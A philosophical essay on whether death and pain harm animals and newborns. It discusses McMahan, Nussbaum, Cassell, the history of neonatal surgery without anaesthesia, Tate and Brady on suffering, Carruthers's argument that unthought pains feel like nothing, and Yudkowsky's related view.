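Discounting the future seems to lead to bad decisions about pain. Harman describes Tommy, a horse with a serious illness. Without treatment, he will live comfortably for five years, then suffer horribly for several months and die. With surgery, he will suffer less severely for two weeks and then have fifteen healthy years. Operating is clearly better, but Harman thought that McMahan's account implied the opposite, because it discounts the pain five years away but not the pain from surgery.

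McMahan replies that Tommy will be alive in five years whichever choice we make and will then have a full-strength interest in not suffering, which we have to consider along with his present interests. This answers the objection as Harman states it, but McMahan admits that it does not work when one of the options is to let the animal die now. Suppose we can save a dying animal, but it will then have a few pleasant days, five years that are neither good nor bad, and finally weeks of intense suffering that nobody can prevent. Because the pleasure is near and the suffering far away, the discount could imply that we should save the animal, which is plainly wrong.

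McMahan's remedy starts from the common belief that the prospect of a miserable life is a reason not to create someone, but the prospect of a happy life is no reason to create them. He argues that when an animal is barely connected to its future, its survival is much like a new animal coming into existence. Its future suffering should therefore count in full against saving it, even if its present interest in avoiding that suffering is weak. Future happiness can still offset suffering, because otherwise we would have a reason to kill any animal that might ever suffer.

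This gives the right answer for the animal that would suffer later, but it works less well when the suffering comes first. If saving an animal means a few days of moderate suffering, then five neutral years, and then ten very happy ones, and the animal has only a weak connection to its future, McMahan's account may imply that it is better to let it die. He concedes that this is implausible, "but it is not highly implausible". This is a significant problem for the account, because a vet who could give a young dog ten very happy years for a few days of discomfort would surely treat it.

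Even with the discount, McMahan doubts that the extra pleasure people get from eating meat usually outweighs what the animals lose by being killed. Farmers usually kill beef cattle at about three years old, though cattle can live for thirty or more, and pigs at about six months, though pigs can live for fifteen years. McMahan suspects that only much simpler animals are wholly unconnected to their futures, and that pigs are more connected than cows, and cows more than chickens.

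### Interrupted projects

Martha Nussbaum gives a different reason why a sense of the future matters. According to the 2026 conference paper *Animals, mental time travel and the harm of death*, she argues that death harms a being by interrupting projects that extend over time, which makes the effort already put into them futile. A bird that dies with its nest half built has gathered the twigs for nothing. Nussbaum thinks that all mammals and birds can have such projects but that fish probably cannot.

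Nussbaum draws a stronger conclusion than Singer or McMahan. *Nature, Toothless and Declawed*, a review of her *Justice for Animals* in The New Atlantis, reports her view that killing an animal with a sense of time is always wrong, except in self-defence or to end chronic suffering. The reviewer objects that interrupting a project is too slight a harm to justify a ban on killing for food, let alone to explain why murder is so terrible. The objection seems right if interrupted projects are meant to be the whole explanation. It is just as wrong to murder a woman who has finished her life's work and not yet started anything new, and a newborn has no projects to interrupt.

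Story notes that Nussbaum argued in an earlier book that painless death can be bad for an animal because it ends the many activities that make up its life, including its social life. This argument is closer to the deprivation account than her argument about projects is, and it applies to more beings.

### What cattle keep from day to day

Story uses evidence about herds to challenge McMahan's claim that most animals are largely unconnected to their futures. Cattle recognise companions by their calls alone. They prefer to graze with and lick particular animals, and some of these attachments last for years. Mothers favour their offspring long after the offspring mature, and calves often form lasting bonds with unrelated calves of the same age. A cow that wakes in the morning looks for her usual companions and already knows how to respond when a dominant cow swings its head at her. Story concludes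 that these relationships make her life a unified whole that death can cut short.

The evidence does not show that a cow imagines next year or remembers particular events from last year. But McMahan's list of connections includes lasting beliefs and character traits, so he should count a lasting attachment too. He already allows that cows are connected to some degree, and Story's evidence is a good reason to think they are more connected than "largely unconnected" suggests.

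Farm conditions also affect what a cow loses by dying. In the United States, young beef cattle often live on open range, where they can form much the same bonds as feral cattle. Dairy farmers usually take calves from their mothers soon after birth, often within hours, and may repeatedly move cows between groups as their milk yield changes. Story infers that death probably destroys fewer valuable relationships for a dairy cow, but only because the farm has already deprived her of them.

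### Mental time travel

Psychologists use the term *mental time travel* for recalling one's own past experiences and imagining possible future ones. A being needs this ability to remember the experience of finding water behind the barn, but not to remember that the water is there. *Animals, mental time travel and the harm of death* argues that Singer, McMahan, Belshaw and Nussbaum all make the harm of death depend on mental time travel, and criticises them on two grounds.

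The evidence is too unsettled to say with confidence whether any non-human animal can picture its own future. Singer cites studies in which scrub jays appear to anticipate the future, but a bird might store food without picturing itself eating it. The same uncertainty affects McMahan's statement that most animals live mostly in the present, and the line Nussbaum draws between birds and fish.

Singer and Nussbaum acknowledge some uncertainty and recommend giving animals the benefit of the doubt. The paper argues that this works less well than it seems. If many kinds of animals can travel mentally in time, the ability probably varies between species and does different things for each. A hen might have some form of it that gives her no desires about next week and no long-term projects. So the more widely we attribute the ability, the less sure we can be that it comes with whatever was supposed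 to make death harmful. Giving animals the benefit of the doubt about the desires and projects themselves, whatever abilities these depend on, would avoid this difficulty.

The paper also criticizes these arguments for exaggerating what mental time travel does for humans. A woman can pay into a pension every month for thirty years without often imagining herself as an old woman. Her settled intentions and habits do much to connect her to her retirement. If human desires and projects can depend on intentions and habits, an animal might have desires about the future, or projects that take time, without being able to imagine its future. The paper describes the evidence that animals have such desires or projects as sparse but suggestive, and concludes that we should take seriously the possibility that an early death harms many animals.

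McMahan can count habits and attachments as connections, so this criticism does less damage to his theory than to his low estimate of how strongly animals are connected to their futures. In the worked example, raising the cow's connection from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise its loss from 10 units to 50. The woman's loss would still be eight times as great, but most of that difference would come from the assumption that she had five times as much good ahead of her.

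## From 1982: pain without suffering in medicine, and the case of newborns

McMahan discounts what a being loses by dying when its mind is only weakly connected to its future, but he counts its present pain in full. In *The Nature of Suffering and the Goals of Medicine*, the American physician Eric Cassell (1982) had argued that suffering itself requires a sense of the future. He distinguished suffering from pain and held that a patient can have either without the other. If he is right, and only suffering matters morally, then we would have no moral reason to help a being that lives wholly in the present, even if it were in terrible pain. Newborns are the obvious test, because in the 1980s many surgeons still operated on them with little or no anaesthetic.

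### Cassell's definition

Cassell describes a 35-year-old sculptor whose breast cancer had spread. She was in severe pain, but she also suffered from what the disease and its treatment did to her appearance, and from losing strength in the hand she sculpted with. Whenever a treatment worked, she was afraid to hope in case it failed. Her doctors could find out which of these things made her suffer only by asking her.

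Cassell defined suffering as "severe distress associated with events that threaten the intactness of the person". This is much narrower than being in a state that is bad for the individual in it. He held that a person has a past, a body, a family, work, secret hopes and an expected future, and that damage to any of these can cause suffering. *Suffering and dying well*, a paper on the aims of palliative care, explains that suffering in this sense is always about something, as fear and hope are. The sufferer must understand an event as a threat to who she is. This seems to require an idea of oneself much like the one Tooley thought necessary for a right to life.

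Cassell's evidence came from patients. One woman controlled the pain in her leg with small doses of codeine while she believed it was sciatica, and needed much more once she learned it was cancer. Some people writhing with kidney stones said they were not suffering, because they knew what the pain was. Patients dying of cancer often stopped suffering once doctors showed them the pain could be controlled, and many then put up with the same pain without drugs.

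Cassell concluded from cases like these that suffering always involves the future. A patient who says she will be overwhelmed if the pain goes on is not overwhelmed yet, so her distress must be about what is coming. In the encyclopedia entry *Pain and Suffering*, Cassell (1995) added that a body has no sense of the future and that "only persons suffer".

The cases show that beliefs about the future can cause or relieve suffering in people who have them, but not that suffering requires such beliefs. Cassell says that people suffer when pain is overwhelming, as it can be when the wall of the aorta tears. A patient already overwhelmed by pain does not need to predict that it will overwhelm her. Cassell's argument about the future therefore fails for overwhelming pain, the kind in which an adult is most like a newborn.

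### Whether infants can suffer on this definition

In *What we talk about when we talk about pediatric suffering*, Tate (2021) interprets Cassell as saying that infants cannot suffer, because they lack language and a sense of the future and cannot give events a meaning. Cassell's definition does seem to imply this about newborns, however bad their pain. But he was more cautious in *Pain and Suffering*, writing that nobody knows whether his criteria apply to newborns and that young children can suffer.

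Pain gives us a reason to relieve it even when it does not amount to suffering in Cassell's sense. The man with the kidney stone is not suffering, by his own account, but he would still like a painkiller. A doctor who refused him one because the patient knew the cause of his pain would be treating him badly. Caring only about suffering in Cassell's sense would therefore be a mistake. It might also imply that a surgeon who operated on a newborn without anaesthetic did the baby no wrong by hurting it.

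Cassell wrote in 1995 that newborns feel "sensory pain and thus require anesthesia and analgesia", and that it matters less whether their pain is like an adult's. He criticized doctors for treating the body and overlooking the person, and he wanted them to relieve suffering as well as pain. His definition of suffering could justify ignoring infants' pain only if someone combined it with the principle that suffering alone matters. Bentham and Singer defended that principle, but they used a much broader idea of suffering.

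### Surgery on newborns

Doctors were operating on newborns without adequate anaesthesia long before Cassell wrote, and for different reasons. Until the late nineteenth century, people believed that children felt pain more intensely than adults, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Evolution of pain management in children holds parallels for animals* (2001). As embryology and neuroscience developed, opinion reversed. In 1968, Swafford and Allan stated that only two of 60 children had needed pain medication after surgery.

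Anand and Hickey (1988), in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*, reviewed the reasons that doctors had given:

- Early studies suggested that newborns react to pinpricks without using the cortex, the outer layer of the brain.
- Many of a newborn's nerve fibres lack myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up signals.
- Newborns might not remember pain, so doctors doubted that they could interpret it as adults do.
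- Some people thought that a pain nobody remembers is unimportant.

The third reason resembles the claim that a being without the concept of pain cannot feel pain. The fourth is a weak ethical claim, because a drug that erased an adult's memory of an operation would not make it acceptable to operate on him while he was awake and in agony.

Anand and Hickey answered the claims about the nervous system. Pain signals in adults also travel along fibres with little or no myelin, and the slower signals in a baby travel a shorter distance. Fibres from the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals, connect to the cortex between 20 and 24 weeks of gestation. Newborns therefore have the anatomy that seems necessary for pain.

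Doctors had also worried about safety. In 1981 Robinson and Gregory showed that preterm babies could safely have a narcotic anaesthetic during surgery. Even they gave no physiological reason for using it, only "philosophic objections" to operating without it.

One common operation on newborns closes a blood vessel near the heart that should have closed by itself after birth. According to a 1980s figure in *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*, 77 percent of the newborns who had it received only a muscle relaxant, or a muscle relaxant with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. A muscle relaxant paralyses a patient without dulling pain, so these babies could not have struggled or cried.

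### The fentanyl trial

In *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues studied 16 preterm babies having this operation. All received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid, at 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight.

Levels of adrenaline, noradrenaline, several other stress hormones and blood sugar changed significantly more in the babies who did not get fentanyl. On the second and third days after surgery, their urine contained more of a substance released when muscle breaks down. They had circulatory and metabolic complications and needed more help from a ventilator.

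The trial included only sixteen babies, but because they were randomly assigned, fentanyl probably caused the difference in hormones. Anand and Hickey report similar results from other randomised trials, including one of the anaesthetic halothane. The benefits of fentanyl outside surgery are less clear. *Fentanyl Exposure Is Associated with Adverse Respiratory Outcomes in Ventilated Preterm Neonates* (2026) describes a trial in which preterm babies on ventilators received it continuously. The drug reduced signs of acute pain from procedures during the first three days but had no effect on prolonged pain, and babies who received it were more likely to still be on a ventilator after a week.

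### What stress hormones show about felt pain

The 1987 trial showed that a newborn's body reacts strongly to surgery and that the opioid fentanyl can suppress the reaction. It did not show that the babies felt anything. Stress hormones also rise for reasons other than pain, and Cassell notes that people in comas may have a faster pulse and higher blood pressure when something damages their bodies. Fentanyl might suppress such a reaction even if the baby felt nothing. Anand and Hickey say that none of their evidence shows whether newborns experience pain as older children and adults do.

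Behaviour is better evidence, though not conclusive. Trained listeners can reliably tell a baby's cry of pain from a cry of hunger or fear. In a randomised study of circumcision without anaesthetic, 90 percent of the circumcised babies showed changes in behaviour for more than 22 hours, compared with 16 percent of the others. A similar study found no such changes when doctors used a local anaesthetic, and for two days those babies were less irritable and more attentive. A simple reflex would hardly affect a baby's behaviour for most of a day. But Carruthers argued in 1989 that a pain must be open to thought to be felt, and someone who accepts this can still say that the babies felt nothing.

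Anand and Hickey concluded that humane considerations apply as forcefully to newborns as to adults in similarly painful situations, and they did not think doctors should wait for this question to be settled. This is reasonable, because the harm of wrongly assuming that babies feel nothing could be enormous, and the babies who received strong anaesthetics also recovered better. Official advice has since moved the same way. The American Academy of Pediatrics policy statement *Prevention and Management of Procedural Pain in the Neonate* (2016) updates earlier recommendations on preventing and treating newborns' pain, and notes that the most premature babies undergo the greatest number of painful procedures. *Barriers to Perinatal Palliative Care Consultation* reports that people caring for very ill newborns still underestimate the burden of disease because they think a newborn cannot feel it.

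### Learning the word "pain"

Part of the difficulty was that the International Association for the Study of Pain's 1979 definition referred to describing pain. A note to it added that pain is always subjective and that each individual "learns the application of the word" through early injuries. Canepa, Raffini and Ramenghi (2024), in *Terminology matters*, object that this is hard or even impossible to apply to newborns. But the note may simply mean that children feel pain first and learn what to call it later. Anand and Hickey wrote that, strictly speaking, the term for newborns should be *nociception*, the nervous system's response to harmful stimuli, because the word "pain" has strong emotional associations.

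The notes to the 2020 revision refer to learning the concept of pain rather than the word. According to the notes, verbal description is only one of several ways to express pain, and a human or animal unable to communicate may still be in pain. A newborn's inability to describe pain is therefore no evidence that it feels none. The notes also state that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to establish that someone is in pain, and this applies to newborns too.

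### Whether Cassell's idea of pain is out of date

In 2019 a critic argued that Cassell contrasts suffering with an outdated theory of pain. Cassell treats pain as the interpretation of nociception, which is triggered by things like heat or a sharp object. But since the late 1970s, pain scientists have held that pain can occur without nociception or a harmful stimulus. Damaged nerves, for example, can cause pain when nothing is injuring the body. The critic concluded that Cassell had overlooked such pains, that his idea of pain might already include suffering, and that his examples of pain without suffering, or suffering without pain, might be examples of two kinds of pain.

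Cassell's 1995 entry supports the second of these points. In it, he says pain includes judging its cause and anticipating its course. A newborn can presumably do neither, so it should have no pain in this full sense, yet Cassell says newborns feel sensory pain. He seems to use "pain" both for the sensation alone and for the sensation together with how a person interprets it.

The third point is less convincing. Cassell mentions parents who suffer when they see their child in pain, and people who suffer because they have lost their life's work. These people need not be in pain themselves, except in a very loose sense of the word. So it seems that people can suffer without pain. It is more doubtful that they can be in severe pain without suffering, and the answer depends largely on how one defines suffering.

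### Tate's objective account

Tate, who provides palliative care for children, thinks doctors misuse the word "suffering" in two opposite ways. Some deny that infants can suffer, because infants cannot say that they do. Others treat suffering as a reason to end an infant's life, which the Groningen protocol in the Netherlands allows for severely ill babies in "hopeless and unbearable suffering". Tate thinks both groups of doctors overlook the particular child.

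Tate objects to Cassell by imagining a sadist slowly boiling a newborn, and says that on any intelligible account the baby would be suffering. Cassell could reply that the baby's terrible pain is horrifying enough. The example shows how far Cassell's use of "suffering" departs from ordinary speech, but not that he would ignore the baby's pain.

Tate proposes that a child suffers when it lacks what it needs to flourish, such as warmth, touch, milk, love and freedom from needless pain. These needs vary from child to child. Tate discusses Esther, a baby with a severe brain malformation who will never walk or talk and will die within a few years. She can still enjoy warmth and gentle touch, so she can flourish in her own way if others look after her. In another case, a baby dying of heart failure is struggling to breathe, and its parents refuse opioids because they fear the drugs will hasten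 its death. Tate says the baby is suffering and that doctors should give the drugs anyway.

This account is *objective* because it makes suffering depend on how a child's life is going and not only on how the child feels. On a *subjective* account, suffering must be experienced. In *The Suffering Body*, van Hooft (2000) had already defended an objective account that defines suffering as the frustration of a being's natural tendencies, which can occur in animals and other organisms. If moral concern followed suffering in that sense, it might extend to the evening primroses that Godfrey-Smith discusses, even if they feel nothing.

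Tate also says that a child's pain is not suffering when the child has to go through it to grow up. Before anaesthetics, a painful operation was the only way to save some babies. By Tate's rule, their pain was not suffering, because they needed the operation and nobody could do it painlessly. But the invention of anaesthetics did not make surgery any more painful for a baby who went without them. Tate could say that the illness already made such a baby suffer, but that would not explain what was bad about the pain of the operation.

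### Must suffering be experienced?

The philosopher Michael Brady defends a subjective account in which suffering is an unpleasant experience combined with a present desire for it to stop. The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld says that to suffer is simply to feel bad overall. Tate objects that this would count every tantrum in a supermarket as suffering.

The table applies the four accounts to three cases. It assumes that the newborn is awake and feels pain.

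| Account | Newborn in surgery without anaesthetic | Adult with a kidney stone who knows what it is | Child with no brain function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassell: distress at a threat to oneself as a person | apparently not | no | no |
| Mayerfeld: feeling bad overall | yes | yes | no |
| Brady: an unpleasant experience and a desire for it to stop | yes, if it can want this | yes, if he wants this | no |
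| Tate: lacking what a child needs to flourish | yes, if the pain is needless | applies only to children | in one sense, yes |

The last column is awkward for Tate, who says that a brain-dead child suffers in the sense that things are not as they should be for it. Tate adds that the child may instead be flourishing if a family loves and cares for it. Many people will find it hard to accept either description of a child who can experience nothing.

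Brady (2025), in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*, argues that objective accounts fail because some suffering is good for us:

1. On an objective account, something counts as suffering only so far as it damages some objective good, such as flourishing or the ability to act.
2. So nothing that promotes that good can be suffering.
3. Appropriate pain and remorse promote every plausible good of this kind. Pain makes us protect an injury, and remorse makes us repair a wrong.
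4. Appropriate pain and remorse are suffering.
5. So objective accounts are false.

Tate's account of children conflicts with the fourth step, because on that account necessary pain is not suffering. Brady replies that grieving for someone we love is part of a good human life and is also obviously suffering. This reply is strong, since anyone who denies that the bereaved suffer seems to do so only to protect a theory.

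The second step is easier to attack. The philosopher Jennifer Corns, who defines suffering as a significant disruption to agency, thinks that remorse is suffering because it disrupts a person's life, and that such disruption is sometimes appropriate. Brady answers that remorse is agency working well. But he admits that grief interferes with enjoyment and work, which are also parts of a good life. An objectivist can therefore say that grief is suffering because of what it damages, even though the ability to grieve is good. In 2026 another writer similarly argued, in reply to Brady, that remorse and the pain of childbirth can lead to something good without being good in themselves. So Brady's argument doesn't refute every objective account, but it counts heavily against Tate's claim that necessary pain is not suffering.

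Tate has since tried to combine the two kinds of account. In *Objective suffering* (2025), he suggests that a subject and the world produce suffering together, so a theory has to include both. The 2026 reply also combines the accounts, treating suffering as an obstacle to flourishing that each person experiences in their own way. It adds that when someone cannot find meaning in their suffering, as an infant cannot, the people around them should help to provide it. Cassell's view seemed to exclude infants because it made the sufferer's own grasp of meaning a condition of suffering, and the reply drops that condition.

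Brady still has to explain how a newborn can want an experience to stop. Tate doubts that he can, and asks whether a newborn who pulls her leg away from a tickling hand is expressing a wish or merely reacting. Brady answers that if infants can want warmth, they can also want unpleasantness to end. He defines a desire as a state that moves a creature to seek some goal, and having such a state does not obviously require concepts.

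That answer would not satisfy Tooley, who thought that even a kitten needs concepts of kinds of feeling to want a sensation to stop. It is also incomplete, because a baby might seek warmth without having any attitude to the unpleasantness of being cold. Mayerfeld's account avoids the problem by requiring no desire. On his view, a newborn in surgery is suffering if it feels bad overall.

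## From 1989: the argument that a pain must be open to thought to count

Mayerfeld and Brady disagree about whether suffering includes a desire, but both assume that a newborn in surgery can feel something. Carruthers (1989), in *Brute Experience*, denied this of newborns and of nearly all animals. He granted that a dog with a broken leg has a pain, meaning a state that makes it limp and whimper. But he argued that this pain does not feel like anything to the dog, and so gives nobody a reason for sympathy. His argument has six steps:

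1. Some experiences guide behaviour without feeling like anything.
2. An experience feels like something only if the one who has it can think about it consciously, in thoughts that the thinker can think about in turn.
3. Dogs, cats, sheep, cattle, pigs and chickens have no such thoughts.
4. So the experiences of these animals, including their pains, feel like nothing.
5. A pain that feels like nothing is not a proper object of moral concern.
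6. So the pains of these animals make no moral claim on us.

Bentham and Singer could accept that a pain nobody feels does not matter. They would object to the theory of consciousness, which implies that a cow feels nothing because it cannot think about its own thoughts. Carruthers later gave up both that theory and the claim that unfelt pains do not matter, but others still defend similar views.

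### Experiences that feel like nothing

Carruthers begins with a driver on a familiar road who is thinking about his summer holiday. The driver "comes to" and realises he has no idea what he has been seeing for the last few minutes. Yet he steered around a double-parked lorry, so he must have seen it. Carruthers adds that when he washes up while listening to a Schubert sonata, he can set a glass neatly between two mugs without being aware of seeing them.

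His other example is *blindsight*. Damage to the striate cortex, the brain's main visual area, can leave people insisting that they see nothing in part of their visual field. But when asked to guess, they do remarkably well at describing the tilt of a line or pointing to a light. They can often catch a ball thrown from their blind side.

Carruthers calls these *nonconscious experiences*. He counts them as experiences because they explain people's actions in the usual way. For example, the driver swerved because he wanted to arrive safely and saw a lorry in his path. Someone who thinks all experiences are conscious by definition could say instead that people sometimes do such things without having any experience. Either way, a dog's skill in finding its way around a room does not prove that it feels anything.

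The blindsight example supports this better than the driver example does. The driver's only evidence that he was unaware of the lorry is that he can't remember it, and he might have been dimly aware of it and forgotten it immediately. The blindsight patient can say that he sees nothing while the light is still shining.

### What makes an experience conscious

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed in 1968 that a mental state is conscious if it makes you believe that you are in it. Carruthers rejected this for two reasons. The first was an example from Tim Williamson. During an argument about functionalism, a theory of the mind, someone notices that he has been calling functionalists "we" and getting angry when others malign them. He evidently believed that he was a functionalist, yet if asked, he might have said he was unsure. So a belief about one's own belief is not enough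 to make that belief conscious. The second reason was that someone who sees a dagger on a desk normally attends to the dagger, not to her experience of seeing it.

Carruthers proposed that an experience is conscious if it is available to conscious thought, and that a thought is conscious if the thinker can think about it in turn. Someone who sees the dagger can think that it is richly ornamented, and then that this judgment was hasty. The driver could not have had such thoughts about the lorry. The blindsight patient can guess correctly when asked what is on his blind side, but he has no thoughts about it unprompted.

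Carruthers argued that being available to the organism as a whole is not enough to make an experience conscious, because the experiences of any earthworm or slug would then be conscious, while the driver's would not. That reasoning works only for people who are already sure that slugs feel nothing. Kretz (2004), in *Peter Carruthers and brute experience*, objects to the whole argument in a similar way, saying that it leaves premises undefended and that the view behind it, shared with Descartes, begs the question against animals.

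Carruthers also offered little support for the claim that animals lack the required thoughts. He assumed that nobody would seriously maintain that dogs or pigs "consciously think things to themselves". He suspected that such thinking depends on language, though he said his argument did not need this to be true. Many people would agree that pigs don't think in this way, but most of them would not have expected such a modest claim to settle whether a pig can feel a burn.

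### Mary and the dog

Carruthers knew of no clear human case of unfelt pain. A soldier who burns his hand on a gun barrel in battle may jerk it away without noticing any pain, but that might be just a reflex. So Carruthers imagined a woman named Mary, who responds to injuries in her legs much as people with blindsight respond to things they aren't aware of seeing. He thought such a case was physically possible because pain signals take two routes through the brain.

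If someone jabs pins into Mary's feet, she grimaces, groans and tries hard to make them stop. Severe damage makes her scream. But she sincerely says she feels nothing. When she twists her ankle, she asks for something to help her relax and stop limping and grinding her teeth, not for a painkiller.

Carruthers asks what a doctor who knows all this should do at an accident where Mary has badly injured her legs and is screaming louder than anyone. He thinks that, unless she is bleeding badly, the doctor should treat the others first, because only their suffering is real. He says animals' suffering isn't real either. Mary's injury can still matter because of what it stops her doing, since she can be consciously disappointed. But he argues that a dog's disappointments are as unfelt as its pains, so its broken leg doesn't matter even indirectly. He concludes that people ought to set aside their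 sympathy for animals whenever it would significantly affect other human beings, and that it is "morally objectionable" to spend money on animals' pain that could go to people.

The doctor's decision seems right, but it depends on Mary's testimony. She presumably knows what a toothache feels like and can say that she feels nothing like it in her ankle. Without that testimony, the doctor should treat her screaming as a sign of pain. Dogs can't give such testimony, so the example shows that pain behaviour can occur without felt pain, but not that this happens in dogs.

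Carruthers could reply that he was not relying on testimony. On his theory, all that matters is that Mary's pain and a dog's pain are both unavailable to conscious thought. But they are unavailable for different reasons. Something in Mary separates the pain in her leg from the rest of her conscious life, so that she could chat about her holiday between screams. The dog's pain is not separated from the rest of its life in this way. It can take up all the dog's attention, put it off its food and make it afraid of the road where the car hit it. Mary resembles a dog only if feeling requires thought, and that is the claim her case was supposed to make more believable.

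Mary's case may still involve suffering, because part of her brain might feel the pain and be unable to report it. Carruthers invented Mary, so he can stipulate that this isn't happening, but a doctor with a real patient like her would have some reason to worry.

### Babies as a useful fiction

Carruthers presumed that babies' pains are also nonconscious, because nobody will seriously say that babies consciously think things to themselves. He still wanted people to sympathise with babies, because a baby's pains, and other people's attitudes to them, are likely to affect the person the baby will become. He compared this to the way parents talk to infants who cannot understand a word, which helps the infants learn to speak. In both cases adults engage in a "useful fiction". No such reason applies to a calf, because it will never become a person.

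On this account, hurting a baby is wrong because of its effect on somebody older. This resembles Kant's view of cruelty to animals and fails in a similar way. Suppose a baby has a fatal heart defect and will die within a week, so she will never become a person whom today's pain could affect. If her parents never find out about the pain, and operating without an anaesthetic does the surgeon no harm, Carruthers can give no reason to use one. Most people would think the baby herself gives the surgeon a very good reason.

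The fiction may also be hard to keep up. Carruthers wanted adults to train themselves out of pitying animals because he thought the pity rested on a mistake. Parents who accepted his theory would have to pity their baby while believing they were making the same mistake. They might manage it, as people do at the theatre, but a parent with a crying baby usually thinks the baby is in pain.

### Higher-order theories and infants

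Carruthers's theory belongs to a family whose main kinds Abbate (2014) distinguishes in *Nonhuman Animals*. On *first-order* theories, such as those of Fred Dretske and Michael Tye, a pain is conscious if it affects, or is ready to affect, the creature's beliefs. The creature need not represent the pain itself, so a great many animals have conscious pains. On *higher-order* theories, the creature must also represent the pain. Some higher-order theorists, including Armstrong, think it does this through a kind of inner perception. That requires no concepts, so their view gives little reason to deny that animals have conscious pains. Others, such as David Rosenthal, think the creature must have a *thought* about its pain. Carruthers required only that it be able to have such a thought, but he set a high standard for such thoughts.

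These theories are attractive because they explain cases like the driver's. He saw the lorry but had no thought about seeing it, so it seemed to him that he had seen nothing. But newborns very probably have no thoughts about their own mental states, so if a conscious pain requires such a thought, a newborn screaming during an operation feels nothing.

Many people think this is enough reason to reject the theory. Carruthers could say that they are begging the question, because they infer that newborns feel pain from behaviour and nerve fibres, and he had argued that neither proves it. He is right about that, but his own theory rests mainly on how well it explains a few odd human cases, and first-order theories can explain some of those too. For example, a first-order theorist can say that the driver's view of the lorry guided his hands but never affected his beliefs. If both theories can explain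 the driver, it is reasonable to prefer the first-order theory, because it doesn't imply that a screaming baby feels nothing.

A first-order theory of consciousness does not guarantee that a pain matters. *Animal Pain* (Allen 2004) reports Tye's view that simple creatures have conscious pains but "never suffer", because suffering requires being cognitively aware of the pain. This makes concepts necessary for suffering, even though the theory of consciousness did not require them for pain. But as with Cassell's narrow definition, a fish's pain is no less bad for the fish if we don't call it suffering.

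### Whether the required thoughts could be simple

Some defenders of higher-order thought have tried to show that animals can meet the standard. Rocco Gennaro argues that the thought needs only an implicit "I", which distinguishes the thinker from things outside it. Robert Lurz removes the "I". Just as people can say that it is raining without meaning that some particular thing is raining, an animal might be aware that *it hurts* without any idea of someone who is hurting.

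Abbate explains that Carruthers thought this too easy because he held that a creature able to think about its own mental states must also be able to think about those of others. Gareth Evans's principle that anyone who has concepts can recombine them supports this view. If an animal can think "I walk", "the fox walks" and "I am in pain", it should also be able to think "the fox is in pain". Few animals seem capable of that. But the principle does not obviously apply to Lurz's proposal, since "it hurts" contains no "I" for the animal to replace with "the fox".

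There is some experimental evidence that animals can monitor their own minds. In a study by Smith and Washburn (2005), monkeys used a joystick to answer questions about visual patterns. Right answers earned a treat and wrong answers led to a timeout, but a monkey could also skip to the next question. Monkeys that skipped hard questions seemed to know that they were unsure, and they didn't need to think about another monkey's mind to do this. Carruthers replied in 2008 that this does not prove that the monkeys cannot think about other minds. A simpler doubt is that the monkeys may have learned which patterns tend to lead to timeouts and avoided those patterns without noticing anything about themselves.

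If Lurz is right, a cow can satisfy a higher-order theory, and Abbate points out that an animal that meets this demanding standard will probably count as conscious on any other theory too. It is less clear whether a newborn meets it. To think that it is in pain, a creature needs some concept of pain, and whether a newborn has one again depends on how strict the test for having a concept is.

### Feelings that nobody reports

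Allen questions the comparison of animals to absent-minded drivers and blindsight patients, on which the 1989 argument depends. The drivers don't remember what they passed, but nothing suggests that animals are similarly unable to remember what they have seen. Blindsight patients don't respond of their own accord to things on their blind side, and experimenters have to train them to guess, whereas animals respond unprompted to what they see all the time.

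The best evidence comes from monkeys with surgical damage to the striate cortex. They differed from normal monkeys in many of the same ways that blindsight patients differ from people with normal sight. If all monkeys saw as blindsight patients do, it would be hard to explain why the damage made this difference. So Carruthers could no longer use blindsight as a model of how animals ordinarily see, though he could still say that normal monkeys merely process more visual information and that none of it feels like anything to them. But Allen thinks that arguments from similarity are weak on both sides, because without a theory nobody knows which similarities matter.

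Arguing from people who can report their experiences to creatures that cannot also raises a general problem. Adult humans can usually think about what they feel, so if an adult has no thoughts about being in pain, that is good evidence that she isn't in pain. A calf's lack of such thoughts is not evidence that it feels no pain, because it would lack them whether it felt pain or not.

Carruthers would answer that being available to thought makes a state conscious, and is not just a sign that it is conscious. In 2000 he defended a version of this view on evolutionary grounds. He argued that animals first evolved unfelt perceptions. Later, some evolved an ability to work out what others were thinking, which needed access to what they themselves saw and heard. This access made their perceptions objects of thought, and so made those perceptions conscious.

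Allen replies that this might explain why people are conscious of sights and sounds, but it hardly explains why they are conscious of the taste of sour milk or the feeling of an empty stomach, which reveal very little about anyone else's mind. Carruthers suggested that the brain needed fewer resources to keep all the senses in one short-term store, where everything is open to thought. Allen doubts this because brains tend to keep only the connections they use. Neither has much direct evidence about what happened, but Carruthers's argument depends on his account being true, so Allen only has to show that it is doubtful.

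The claim that animals cannot think about other minds is also doubtful. Daniel Povinelli found in 1996 that chimpanzees begging from people did not seem to understand that eyes see. A few years later, Brian Hare and colleagues had chimpanzees compete with each other for food and concluded that they sometimes know what a rival can see. Chimpanzees might therefore be conscious even on Carruthers's theory. These results would not show the same for cows, which nobody had tested in this way.

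### Yudkowsky on minds that model themselves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, has defended a similar view outside academic philosophy since at least 2014. In a Facebook post that year, he wrote that a pig grunting with satisfaction is not having a simpler version of human pleasure, because it lacks most of the reflective machinery that he thinks creates someone to feel the pleasure. He compared the pig to a small neural network, which nobody expects to feel pain when a mistake leads to a change in its settings.

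In the LessWrong post *I Really Don’t Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky’s Position on Consciousness*, Jemist (2021) quotes several more of Yudkowsky's statements. Yudkowsky says that once a mind models itself, even a very simple process added to it will feel like something, because there is then someone for it to happen to. He would be "truly shocked" to find that newborns are sentient. He is still very averse to anyone hurting them, because he worries that the pain might make their later, sentient lives worse. Carruthers gave nearly the same reason, and neither applies to a baby who is about to die. Yudkowsky also gives "serious consideration" to the idea that he is conscious only when he wonders whether he is.

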